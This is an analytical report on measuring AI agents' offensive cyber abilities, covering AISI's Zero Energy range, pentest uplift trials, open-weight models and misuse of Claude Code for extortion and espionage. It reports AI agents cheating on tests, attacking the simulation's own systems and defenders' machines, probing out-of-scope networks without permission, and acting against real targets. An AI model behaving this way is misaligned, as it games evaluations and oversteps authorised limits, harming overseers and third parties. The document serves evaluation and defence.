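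The table is therefore not a reliable guide to when agents will complete whole attacks. At the faster of AISI's two rates, agents would take more than two years to progress from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the 20-hour attack in The Last Ones about seven months after Sonnet 4.5 came out. It succeeded in three attempts out of ten rather than four out of five, with a much larger budget and on a different kind of task. Still, a prediction based on the trend would have put the first completion of that range more than a year too late.

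Open-weight models are some months behind the frontier. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 and the strongest open-weight model it had then tested, got as far in The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. On the shorter tasks, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind. Through most of 2025, the gap between open-weight models and the frontier was six to ten months.

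Open-weight models can also be very cheap to run. A full run in The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. If the gap of four to seven months held, open-weight models would match November 2026's best model between March and June 2027. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that closed models made in April.

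### Zero Energy

AISI needed a harder test, so it spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network follows many practices that security specialists recommend.

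The biggest change from the earlier ranges is that AISI planted no route through Zero Energy, as its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. An agent in The Last Ones could be sure that a solution existed, but in Zero Energy it had to find a weakness that the people who secured the network had missed. The agent's instructions gave only a general goal, to compromise the company's network, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”，英国提醒企业：赶紧查漏洞！*.

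AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Over four days in November, before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, an early version of that model succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and an infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. In a post that Constantin quotes, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

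| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. All of these figures work out to around $10 an hour, so the newer model seems to have been cheaper because it finished sooner, not because its computing cost less per hour.

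It would be useful to compare the five hours the AI took to pass the test with the time skilled people would need to attack the same network. Several reports instead compare it with the five months, as Chen does in a subheading. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that those months were spent building the test.

According to Thesis9, AISI saw both Astra models treat the network as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, testing them with experiments and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its ranges before. An agent that can only apply known techniques needs a network with a known weakness. These agents found a way into a network whose builders had tried to leave none, which is the strongest reason to think that the result doesn't just reflect one network's poor security. AISI said it supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both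 models for cyber capability.

### The head start

A setup error gave the models more access to Zero Energy's internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no usernames or passwords, but AISI says they in effect started from assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The error can't explain the whole result, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. But because of it, nobody knows how the Astra models would have done from outside those systems.

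Agents in the earlier ranges also started with access, so AISI has not yet published a range result for an attack that includes the break-in. AISI's researchers call an attack "end-to-end" if the agent plans and carries out everything from initial access onwards. For an attacker who starts with no access, end-to-end automation must also include the break-in, so these tests cover most of such an attack but not all of it.

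This gap affects whether an attack counts as automated from start to finish more than it affects how dangerous the attack is. Criminals can get a foothold with a stolen password or a fraudulent email, then leave the rest to an agent. They would still have to spend time on each victim, but their part would take less skill than the agent's.

Other features of the test made it easier or harder than real life. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team, so the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage in a live network. It was also smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud systems and no real users. Thesis9 notes that a small network has fewer ways in but is also easier to search. The models had no internet access, whereas a real attacker's agent could look things up. AISI had routinely allowed internet access in its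 cyber tests before AISI agents took hostile action against real targets in July. AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a test that a model always passes can't show how much more it could do.

### How much 12 out of 12 proves

A model that succeeds 12 times in a row may still fail sometimes. If its true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 12 successes is *p*¹². The lowest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

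$$p^{12} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.78$$

GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy could therefore be as low as about 78%. The same method gives a lower bound for each of the other results:

| Range | Model | Successful runs | Lower bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 9% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 9% |
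| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 30% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 9% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 76% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 78% |

A 78% success rate is nearly as useful to an attacker as 100%, because two independent attempts cost a few hundred dollars and give a 95% chance of at least one success.

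The bigger uncertainty is about other networks. All 12 runs took place on Zero Energy, so they provide much stronger evidence about that network than about others. If we assume that a model can either beat a given network or not, AISI has only one data point for estimating the share of hardened networks it can beat. One success in one trial gives a lower bound of only 5%. The true share is probably far higher, given how the models worked and how careful the builders were, but that is a judgement rather than a statistical result.

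Models can also cheat by exploiting the test rather than the network to get the answer, which can make it look as if they have completed an attack. In July AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone therefore needs to check how the model succeeded in each run. AISI's description of the Astra models' hypotheses and experiments is more useful for this than the score of 12 out of 12.

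### Starting from outside

AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it, to measure breaking in separately from what follows. If an agent succeeds from outside, given only a general goal and no passwords, it will have automated the whole attack on that network. An agent that succeeds only from the foothold would still need a person or a stolen password for the first step.

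A more general answer would require tests on more networks, preferably from different builders so that one team's blind spots don't skew the result. If an agent started outside five networks and completed the attack on all of them, the lower bound on its success rate across similar networks would be 55%. Raising that bound to 90% would take 29 networks without a failure. At five months per network, one team would need 12 years to build them.

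Testing on real networks would provide the variety much sooner. Companies already hire testers to attack their systems with permission, and AISI said in April that it would track how such tests go when AI runs them. But an AI agent running such a test may go on to attack the company's suppliers, as McKerchar warned.

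## Do the test results hold against hardened and defended systems?

A hardened system has few weaknesses an attacker can use, because its owner has installed updates, turned off unneeded features and added several layers of protection. A defended system also has people or programs that watch for intruders and remove them. Current AI agents can break into some hardened systems, both simulated and real. There is much less evidence about defended systems, but it suggests agents are better at breaking in than at staying hidden. As of early December 2026, nobody had published a test of the strongest models against a working security team.

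### What simulated networks leave out

Zero Energy, the hardened network that OpenAI's Astra models beat, had no security team. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other gaps. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they worked badly in the simulation, and the machines had only updates from before September 2026. The network also had none of the old software that companies accumulate over the years.

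Old software probably helps the attacker. According to the NCSC's *Cyber chief*, an announcement from November 2026, "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations with longstanding weaknesses that AI can find and exploit. Even well-maintained software needs constant repair. Martin reports that the project behind the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Each fix protects only the machines it is installed on. In this respect, Zero Energy was harder to attack than many real networks.

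Most tests on simulated networks also leave out the break-in. Agents can get in from outside when security is weak. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Criminals' agents have similarly got in through weaknesses that the NCSC says were not new. These cases don't show whether an agent could get into a well-maintained network without a stolen password. It might need a previously unknown flaw in software that outsiders can reach, and tests on real software show that agents can find some such flaws.

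### People and agents on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problems of simulation by using a real network. Ten paid professionals and several AI agents looked for vulnerabilities in a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The participants had student-level accounts, and the comparison covered up to ten hours of work. Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and severity.

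The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, uses one model to supervise other models. A version that combined models from several companies came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 reports were valid. Of the ready-made agents, two refused the task, one stalled early, and the rest scored below most of the professionals.

The paper's summary reports that ARTEMIS came second and that it cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but these results come from different versions of ARTEMIS. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. The $18 version, which used only OpenAI's GPT-5, came seventh, and just over half of its reports were valid. In 2025, when these models were current, an agent as good as the best professionals cost about as much as a professional.

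The network's age affected the results. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that modern browsers would not open, while the professionals who tried it gave up. But eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw accessible through a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS missed until the researchers gave it hints.

The study can't show whether the agents would have escaped notice. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The professionals received the same help, so the comparison between people and agents is fairer than any comparison with a real attack.

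### FrontierCyber

FrontierCyber, a set of tests from the security company Irregular, uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Irregular gives the agent an objective but plants no flaw and supplies no route. Depending on the task, the agent may need to discover a zero-day or exploit a known flaw in a realistic setup. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

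| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Irregular worked on these tests with OpenAI, which sells the model, so the figures come from interested parties. However, they include many failures.

The levels are Irregular's predictions of each challenge's difficulty, and they were not very accurate. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol's success rate hardly changed from Easy to Hard. The failure on Elite challenges is also limited evidence, because there were only seven. If Astra had the same 39% chance on each of them as on a Hard challenge, it would fail all seven about 3% of the time (0.61^7). The Elite challenges are therefore probably harder for Astra, but its true success rate on them could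 be as high as 35%.

Astra found several zero-days in widely used products, including one in a cloud database system that an outsider could exploit without an account. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In one browser test, Irregular had switched off a major layer of protection that an attacker would normally also have to get past.

OpenAI's own experts got a different result. They gave Astra a goal, the source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents, and intervened only to keep the test safe and check the results. Astra found previously unknown flaws and built working exploits in both a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built the browser exploit first for a version that turned out to lack some protections, and then for the official release.

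Irregular's agents had no internet access, so the extra resources may explain why Astra did better in OpenAI's tests. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened". Either way, an organisation cannot assume that up-to-date software will keep out an agent with this much support.

### ExploitBench and contamination

A test is contaminated when the model's training data included the answers or something close to them. *ExploitBench* (2026) could be contaminated because it uses published flaws. All 41 are in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the agent receives a description of each flaw and the change that fixed it, then tries to build an exploit. Testers record which of 16 capabilities it demonstrates over five attempts. It earns full marks for a flaw if any attempt ends with the agent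 able to run any code.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 100% for Astra and 78.5% for Sol. OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated the results. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled.

OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on these and Sol scored 5.5%. OpenAI says that a limit on the number of turns held Sol back, and that Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits.

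Contamination may not explain the whole drop from 100% to 39%. The public score credits an agent's best work over five attempts, whereas the newer one is probably an average over many attempts. The score of 39% can't be a simple count of flaws exploited, since 39% of 20 is 7.8. If Astra had a 39% chance on every attempt at every flaw, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts would be

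$$1 - (1 - 0.39)^5 \approx 0.92$$

An agent will exploit some flaws nearly every time and others never, so a best-of-five score would fall between 39% and 92%. OpenAI says some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's rules, which would also lower the score.

The newer set is still the better guide to what an attacker could do. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can learn from it where the flaw was and target anyone who hasn't installed it. Attackers working from a new fix can't rely on a model's memory of old exploits. The newer set also shows a bigger difference between the models. Astra's score was 1.3 times Sol's on the public set but 3.4 times Sol's on the recent flaws, even using the higher figure for Sol. The public set therefore overstates what both models can do and understates how much better Astra, the newer model, is.

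*ExploitGym* (2026) is broader, with 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, and testers can vary the defences around them. OpenAI used an updated version with 869 challenges. The benchmark gives no credit for partial progress, and an AI judge checks that the agent exploited the intended flaw, which rules out the kind of substitution Astra made in ExploitBench. Astra succeeded on 42.4% of the challenges and Sol on 30.3%. These flaws were also already known, so contamination could have raised the scores. OpenAI's agents were working on this benchmark when they attacked Hugging Face.

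### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI has its own definition of Critical cyber capability, the level above High in its safety framework. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), making Astra the first model to receive it.

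A model has to meet only one of two conditions. The zero-day condition requires it to find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them, with no human help. The whole-attack condition requires it to devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal". The tests bear on these conditions as follows:

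| Test | Zero-day condition | Whole-attack condition |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench and ExploitGym | Little evidence, since most of the work starts from known flaws | No evidence, since the agent doesn't carry out a whole attack |
| FrontierCyber | Partial: zero-days in several real products, but none fully hardened | Little evidence |
| OpenAI's browser and operating-system tests | Strong for two hardened products | Little evidence |
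| CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks | Little evidence | Partial: success on 9 of 10 scenarios at least once |
| Zero Energy | Little evidence, since the network is simulated | Strong, apart from the agents' head start |

The evidence for the "hardened" part of the zero-day condition is good, and the evidence for the "many" part is weaker. A browser and an operating system are important targets, but they are only two products. FrontierCyber adds more products, though it isn't clear that they were hardened enough to count.

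The best evidence for the whole-attack condition came three months after OpenAI's decision. On Zero Energy, both Astra models worked out new techniques from a general goal, but they were given a head start and did not have to break in. In September, OpenAI had to rely mostly on the zero-day condition. Its case was reasonable but depended on interpreting "many" generously.

The rating could help OpenAI advertise Astra as a powerful model. But it also obliged the company to strengthen its safeguards, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, so the company had a reason not to give the rating lightly. Neither condition for a Critical rating involves a security team, so a model could deserve the rating and still set off alarms in the first hour of an attack.

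### Staying unnoticed

The risks of a failed step and of an alarm both grow with the length of an attack, but an agent can retry a failed step and can't undo an alarm. If each action has an independent 1% chance of causing an alarm that somebody acts on, an agent is more likely than not to have been noticed after 69 actions. Recovering from errors makes long attacks possible in simulations, but against a defended system every retry is another chance to set off an alarm.

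Irregular's results suggest that agents have improved less at hiding than at breaking in. In its shorter exercises, Astra's average success rate was 100% both at attacking networks and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from Sol's 94% and 85%. On evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Astra solved 20 of the 22 exercises at least once, so the two it never solved must both have tested evasion.

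*StealthBench* (2026) found a similar weakness across the model families it covered. Agents could solve some tasks only by acting recklessly. But AI judges decided which actions were reckless, and the researchers did not check whether real security products would have raised an alarm.

Commercial security products don't always detect AI agents' activity. When AISI ran agents against a copy of its own systems, protected by the same detection tools as the originals, a basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the agents' activity as a security event. AISI also had more advanced monitoring, so this was a failure of one product rather than of the whole defence, but a small company may have only the basic product.

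### Agents against defenders

Detecting an attack is useful only if someone stops it in time. In attack-and-defence contests, each team protects its own machine while trying to break into its opponent's. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran 23 such matches between AI teams, each lasting 15 minutes. Every agent used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, and the defender had full control of the team's machine.

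Defenders did better than attackers only when any fix counted as a success. They fixed at least one vulnerability in 54.3% of cases, while attackers got into the opposing machine in 28.3%. But a fix that shuts down a company's web shop is of little use. The defenders' rate fell to 23.9% when the researchers counted only cases in which the defender fixed something and kept its services running, and to 15.2% when they also required that no attacker got in.

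The researchers found no significant difference between attack and defence under these stricter rules, but with only 46 team results, this is weak evidence that the two sides are equal. Attackers failed to get in about 72% of the time, often without a successful defence by the other side, so the two measures are not opposites. The researchers, some of whom work for a company that sells the software behind the agents, conclude by urging defenders to adopt such tools.

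*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes longer contests on simulated networks. In one, an AI defender detected the attack after 32 minutes and contained it after 48. In another, the attacker took over 11 machines, the same number as with no defender. That defender had an early advantage in detection but lost it because it failed to replace compromised passwords and locked itself out of its own systems.

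GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, and its median run took more than 15. A team that could detect and contain an attack within 48 minutes would have time to stop all of those runs, provided that the agent did something noticeable early on. A company whose security staff go home for the weekend might not respond in time, because an agent that started at six on Friday evening and took the median time would finish before half past nine on Saturday morning.

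### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would use a hardened network with real services, old software and people working on it. The agent would start outside, with only a general goal, and face a staffed security team that didn't know when the attack would come. The same team would also face skilled human attackers, so that testers could tell a strong agent from a weak defence. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), which tests AI attackers against an AI defender, has scoring rules that such a test could use. An attack counts as a compromise if the agent gains network-wide control or spreads to at least three machines. The defence succeeds if the agent takes over no machines, or takes over one and gets no further. The researchers also record the time from the attacker's first visible action to its first detection.

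Such a test would need many runs. If the defenders stopped 12 attacks out of 12, their true success rate could be as low as 78%. At a 78% success rate, an attacker paying $168 per attempt would spend about $760 per break-in. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of attacks get through, the defenders would have to stop 299 attacks in a row. If each attack lasted as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, that would take about 4,600 hours of staffed defence.

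The sandbox would also have to be unusually secure. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, attackers that met a successful defence began attacking the systems that ran the simulation, including the defender's machine, until the researchers explicitly prohibited this in their instructions.

Nobody has published a test that combines all of these conditions. Lin and colleagues used a live network, but its staff let the attacks through. The contests had active defenders, but these were AI agents on simulated systems. In April, AISI said it planned to test models on ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, but it has not yet published results from such a range.

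## How much AI adds to what a person can do

An AI agent might only save a skilled criminal some time, while a beginner might become able to carry out an attack they could never have managed before. Researchers measure this uplift by comparing people who have AI with similar people who have only the internet and ordinary hacking tools:

$$U = p_{\text{AI}} - p_{\text{tools}}$$

Here *U* is the uplift, and the other two terms are the shares of each group that succeed.

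### Why small trials miss real effects

Suppose 200 people try to copy the customer database from a replica of the garden-centre chain's network, and researchers pick 100 of them at random to use AI. Of those 100, 20 succeed, compared with 10 of the others. AI has doubled the success rate, an uplift of 10 percentage points. The researchers choose at random because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more determined. The group without AI needs internet access because otherwise the measured uplift would include the benefit of instructions that anyone can look up.

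Now suppose the true success rates are the same, but each group has only 40 people. On average, eight people succeed with AI and four without. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. With groups this small, a difference has to be about seven people to be significant, so the trial would detect the doubling only about a quarter of the time. To detect it four times out of five, the researchers would need about 200 people in each group.

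The result also depends on how difficult the task is. If the replica is so secure that nobody gets the database, the measured uplift is zero, even if the people with AI get much further than the people without it.

### RAND's two studies

AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a trial with people below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 participants attempted three attack chains between September 2025 and January 2026. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half of the participants could use AI models from 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

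AI's effect on whether people completed whole chains was generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. The researchers think AI gave them some basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both.

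The 18-point gain was not statistically significant, which is a reason to run a bigger trial rather than evidence that AI doesn't help. If novices made up half of the participants, and 20% of those without AI completed the easiest chain, the 95% range around the estimate would run from about −2 to 38 points. Refusals also held people back. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of them needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured what people could get from released products with their safeguards on, whereas most capability tests switch the safeguards off.

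A month after publishing the trial, RAND published a study with a very different result. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running two of the company's 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking into their instructions and stepped in only when a program had stopped responding. They concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could now carry out attacks that had been beyond both novices and fairly technical users in 2025.

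No novices took part in the second study, so this conclusion is an inference from how little the researchers had to do. The cost may also be slightly understated, because one model built on progress that a different model had left on a target. Nobody was defending the targets. Sperisen and colleagues say that exercises of this kind are nearly too easy to be useful, and that future tests will probably need defenders who can respond.

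The two studies are compatible because the first measured how much AI helps a person do a task, while the second measured AI doing the task in the person's place. Someone using a chatbot has to ask a useful question, understand the answer, act on it and work out what went wrong, and can fail at any of these. An agent does all of this itself. If an agent nearly always finishes a task, anyone who can start the agent can nearly always get it done, whatever their own skill. On the harder chains, where almost nobody had succeeded, such an agent would raise the success rate by close to 100 percentage points.

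The second study used better models and also changed how they were used, so it can't show how much of the difference came from each.

### GPT-5 in hacking contests

GPT-5, one of the models in RAND's trial, was already doing well in hacking contests when the trial began recruiting the people who struggled with it. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe entering it in three capture-the-flag contests whose organisers had written new challenges, so it could not have seen the answers in training. They pasted each challenge into ChatGPT with a short standard prompt, or used OpenAI's programming agent.

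| Contest, 2025 | GPT-5's place | Active teams |
|---|---|---|
| ASIS CTF qualifier | 25th | 368 |
| CorCTF | 49th | 474 |
| snakeCTF qualifier | 43rd | 518 |

In the ASIS contest, one of the hardest of the year, GPT-5 finished one place behind the team ranked third in the world and one ahead of the team ranked seventh. But it solved only ten challenges across all three contests, or about three per contest. That was enough to place it in roughly the top tenth, so many of the teams it beat must have solved very few. It spent a third of the ASIS contest in the top three before slipping to 25th, which suggests it solved what it could quickly and then stalled while the best teams kept solving more.

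The gap between GPT-5's results and those of RAND's participants is probably due in part to the tasks, since contest challenges are separate puzzles and RAND's participants had to complete chains of steps. Reworr and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that AI still needed people to link individual exploits into a whole operation.

The contest placings are now mainly of historical interest because models have improved since. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models' success rate on the company's hardest private puzzles was near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Thirteen months after the contest paper, AISI reported that agents had compromised an entire network, Zero Energy, without human help.

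### Novices or experts

RAND's trial suggests that novices gain most from AI. They had a larger gain on the easiest chain, and those who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences were not statistically significant.

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, found that AI agents helped elite teams most in a three-day contest with 36 challenges. It compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. In a release published by the trade fair Tech Show Frankfurt, the company reported up to 4.1 times the output for elite teams with AI, but only 1.4 times across all teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reported weaker outcomes for less-skilled teams. The teams chose whether to use AI, so some of the apparent uplift may be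 because keener and better-equipped teams were more likely to choose it.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) is a randomised study of 40 people with experience of penetration testing, which means attacking systems with the owner's permission. The researchers matched them into 20 pairs of similar skill and randomly chose one person in each pair to have access to Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to find weaknesses in a simulated company network, starting from outside it.

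With AI, 13 of the 20 got into the internal network, compared with three without it, a difference of 50 percentage points. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand (ignoring the pairing). Experienced people can therefore gain a great deal from a recent agent, although the best individual score came from someone working without AI.

The researchers also ran the agent alone. It found 22 valid weaknesses, more than the average participant in either group, but never reached the internal network because it kept working on one application. When a participant's AI stalled on the same application, the participant told it to try another and got in. Yu and colleagues conclude that people and AI together can make progress that is difficult for either alone. The evidence is good that this progress is difficult for people alone, but the agent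 was run alone only once, and even an agent that succeeded 90% of the time would fail one run in ten.

These results make sense together if the answer depends on whether the agent can finish the task by itself. The following figures are invented:

| Task | Novice without AI | Novice with agent | Expert without AI | Expert with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can finish it alone | 2% | 95% | 60% | 97% |
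| The agent needs direction | 0% | 5% | 15% | 65% |

On the first task, the novice gains 93 points and the expert gains 37, because the novice started lower. On the second, the expert gains 50 points and the novice gains 5, because only the expert can tell when the agent is pursuing an unproductive approach. As agents improve, more tasks become like the first one. RAND's harder chains made that change in less than a year.

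AI also made people more likely to act against systems outside their authorised scope. In Yu and colleagues' study, 15 of the 20 participants with AI did so at least once, compared with two of the 20 without. Participants with AI took 505 such actions, most of them by four people, while those without took eight. In one case, the AI found a network that its instructions excluded and began testing it without asking. In another, the AI listed an excluded network among its suggestions, the participant chose it, and the AI treated that choice as permission. A person supervising an agent can therefore cause an accidental attack by approving a suggestion too quickly.

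*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) estimates AI's effect on the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success and the harm done. These effects multiply, so if AI doubled the number of attackers, doubled how often each attacked and raised the success rate by half, there would be six times as many successful attacks. A trial that measured only the success rate would miss the first two changes. Uplift for novices matters so much because it can increase both the number of attackers and their success rate.

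### Open-weight models

The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them and withdraw the model. AISI points out that the developer of an open-weight model permanently loses these options once the files are public, because users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines. Criminals already use open-weight models. Defenders benefit from them too, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives the example of Hugging Face, which used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to defend itself.

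The lag between closed and open-weight models determines how long developers can restrict any uplift their models provide. The most recent measurement, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), compares the two models on three new cyber ranges with stronger security than its earlier ones. Anthropic's Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so anyone could download a comparable model about five months later. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

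Open-weight models have therefore repeated the jump that closed models made in April. AISI thinks they remain about as far behind closed models as they were in July, when the lag was four to seven months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined several tests into an index and found a similar lag of six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

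Open models that lag the best closed models by a few months can still be much less capable. At AISI's February estimate of the doubling time for task length, a lag of four to seven months means that the best closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open models can. On some tasks the difference is greater. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by AISI and its US counterpart in which Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 41 chances to build an exploit of the highest severity and built none, while the leading closed models built 20.

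That result counts against *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a commentary on the security site Lawfare. It argues that freely available models are already so useful to attackers that offensive capabilities can no longer be kept from them. In July, limits on access to the best closed models were still keeping something valuable from attackers. But a limit that works for five months does no more than give defenders time to prepare.

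Moonshot said it removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the model's files (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). This may have made the model weaker, but it still matched the best closed models of June.

### A trial that could settle the question

A better trial would randomly assign novices and experts to use either current AI agents or ordinary tools. Participants would have a realistic goal, such as copying a particular file out of a network that a security team is defending. The researchers would record how long participants persisted and what they attacked outside their assigned scope. They would also run the agent alone many times to see what the person contributes.

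Trials need more participants to detect smaller effects. About 14 people per group are enough for an 80% chance of detecting an uplift as large as the one Yu and colleagues found, from 15% to 65%. Testing whether novices gain 10 percentage points more than experts would take about 400 people in each of four groups if success rates were 10–20%. That is 1,600 people in all, ten times the size of RAND's trial.

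It may become difficult to find people for the comparison group, which works without AI. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, mostly in China, and 159 of them had used AI tools for that work in the previous year. A study that asked such people to work without AI would measure the value of tools they already use, and some may be out of practice at working without them.

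Slow trials are also a problem. RAND published the results of its trial in May 2026, eight months after it began. If open-weight models keep trailing closed models by as much as they do now, they could match the closed models in a trial before its results come out. RAND recommends standard benchmarks for uplift, which would let researchers repeat the same trial with each new generation of agents instead of designing a new one.

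## What attackers have done with AI agents

Criminals and government spies have used AI agents in real attacks since at least the summer of 2025. In most public accounts, agents do most of the technical work, while people choose the targets, approve important steps and decide what to do with the stolen data. Nearly all these accounts come from AI companies, victims or government agencies, and outsiders can check few of the details.

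### Extortion with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes how a criminal, labelled GTG-2002, used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

The agent looked for vulnerable systems, collected passwords, helped the criminal get further into the networks and sorted the stolen files. It also read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote a ransom note for each victim. Demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000. Anthropic does not say how much the victims paid. The work of extorting each victim limits how many small companies are worth attacking, and the agent took over part of that work.

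The criminal set the aim, gave the agent written instructions about methods and priorities, and misled it about the purpose of the work. Anthropic wrote in August that Claude Code made "both tactical and strategic decisions", but three months later that humans had been "very much in the loop". Both descriptions are accurate if the agent made many of the choices while a person kept steering it. The attack was therefore not automated from end to end. Anthropic is the only source for this account, and it could see what the criminal did with Claude but not everything that happened on the victims' networks.

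### Espionage against about 30 targets

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which it estimates AI did 80–90% of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

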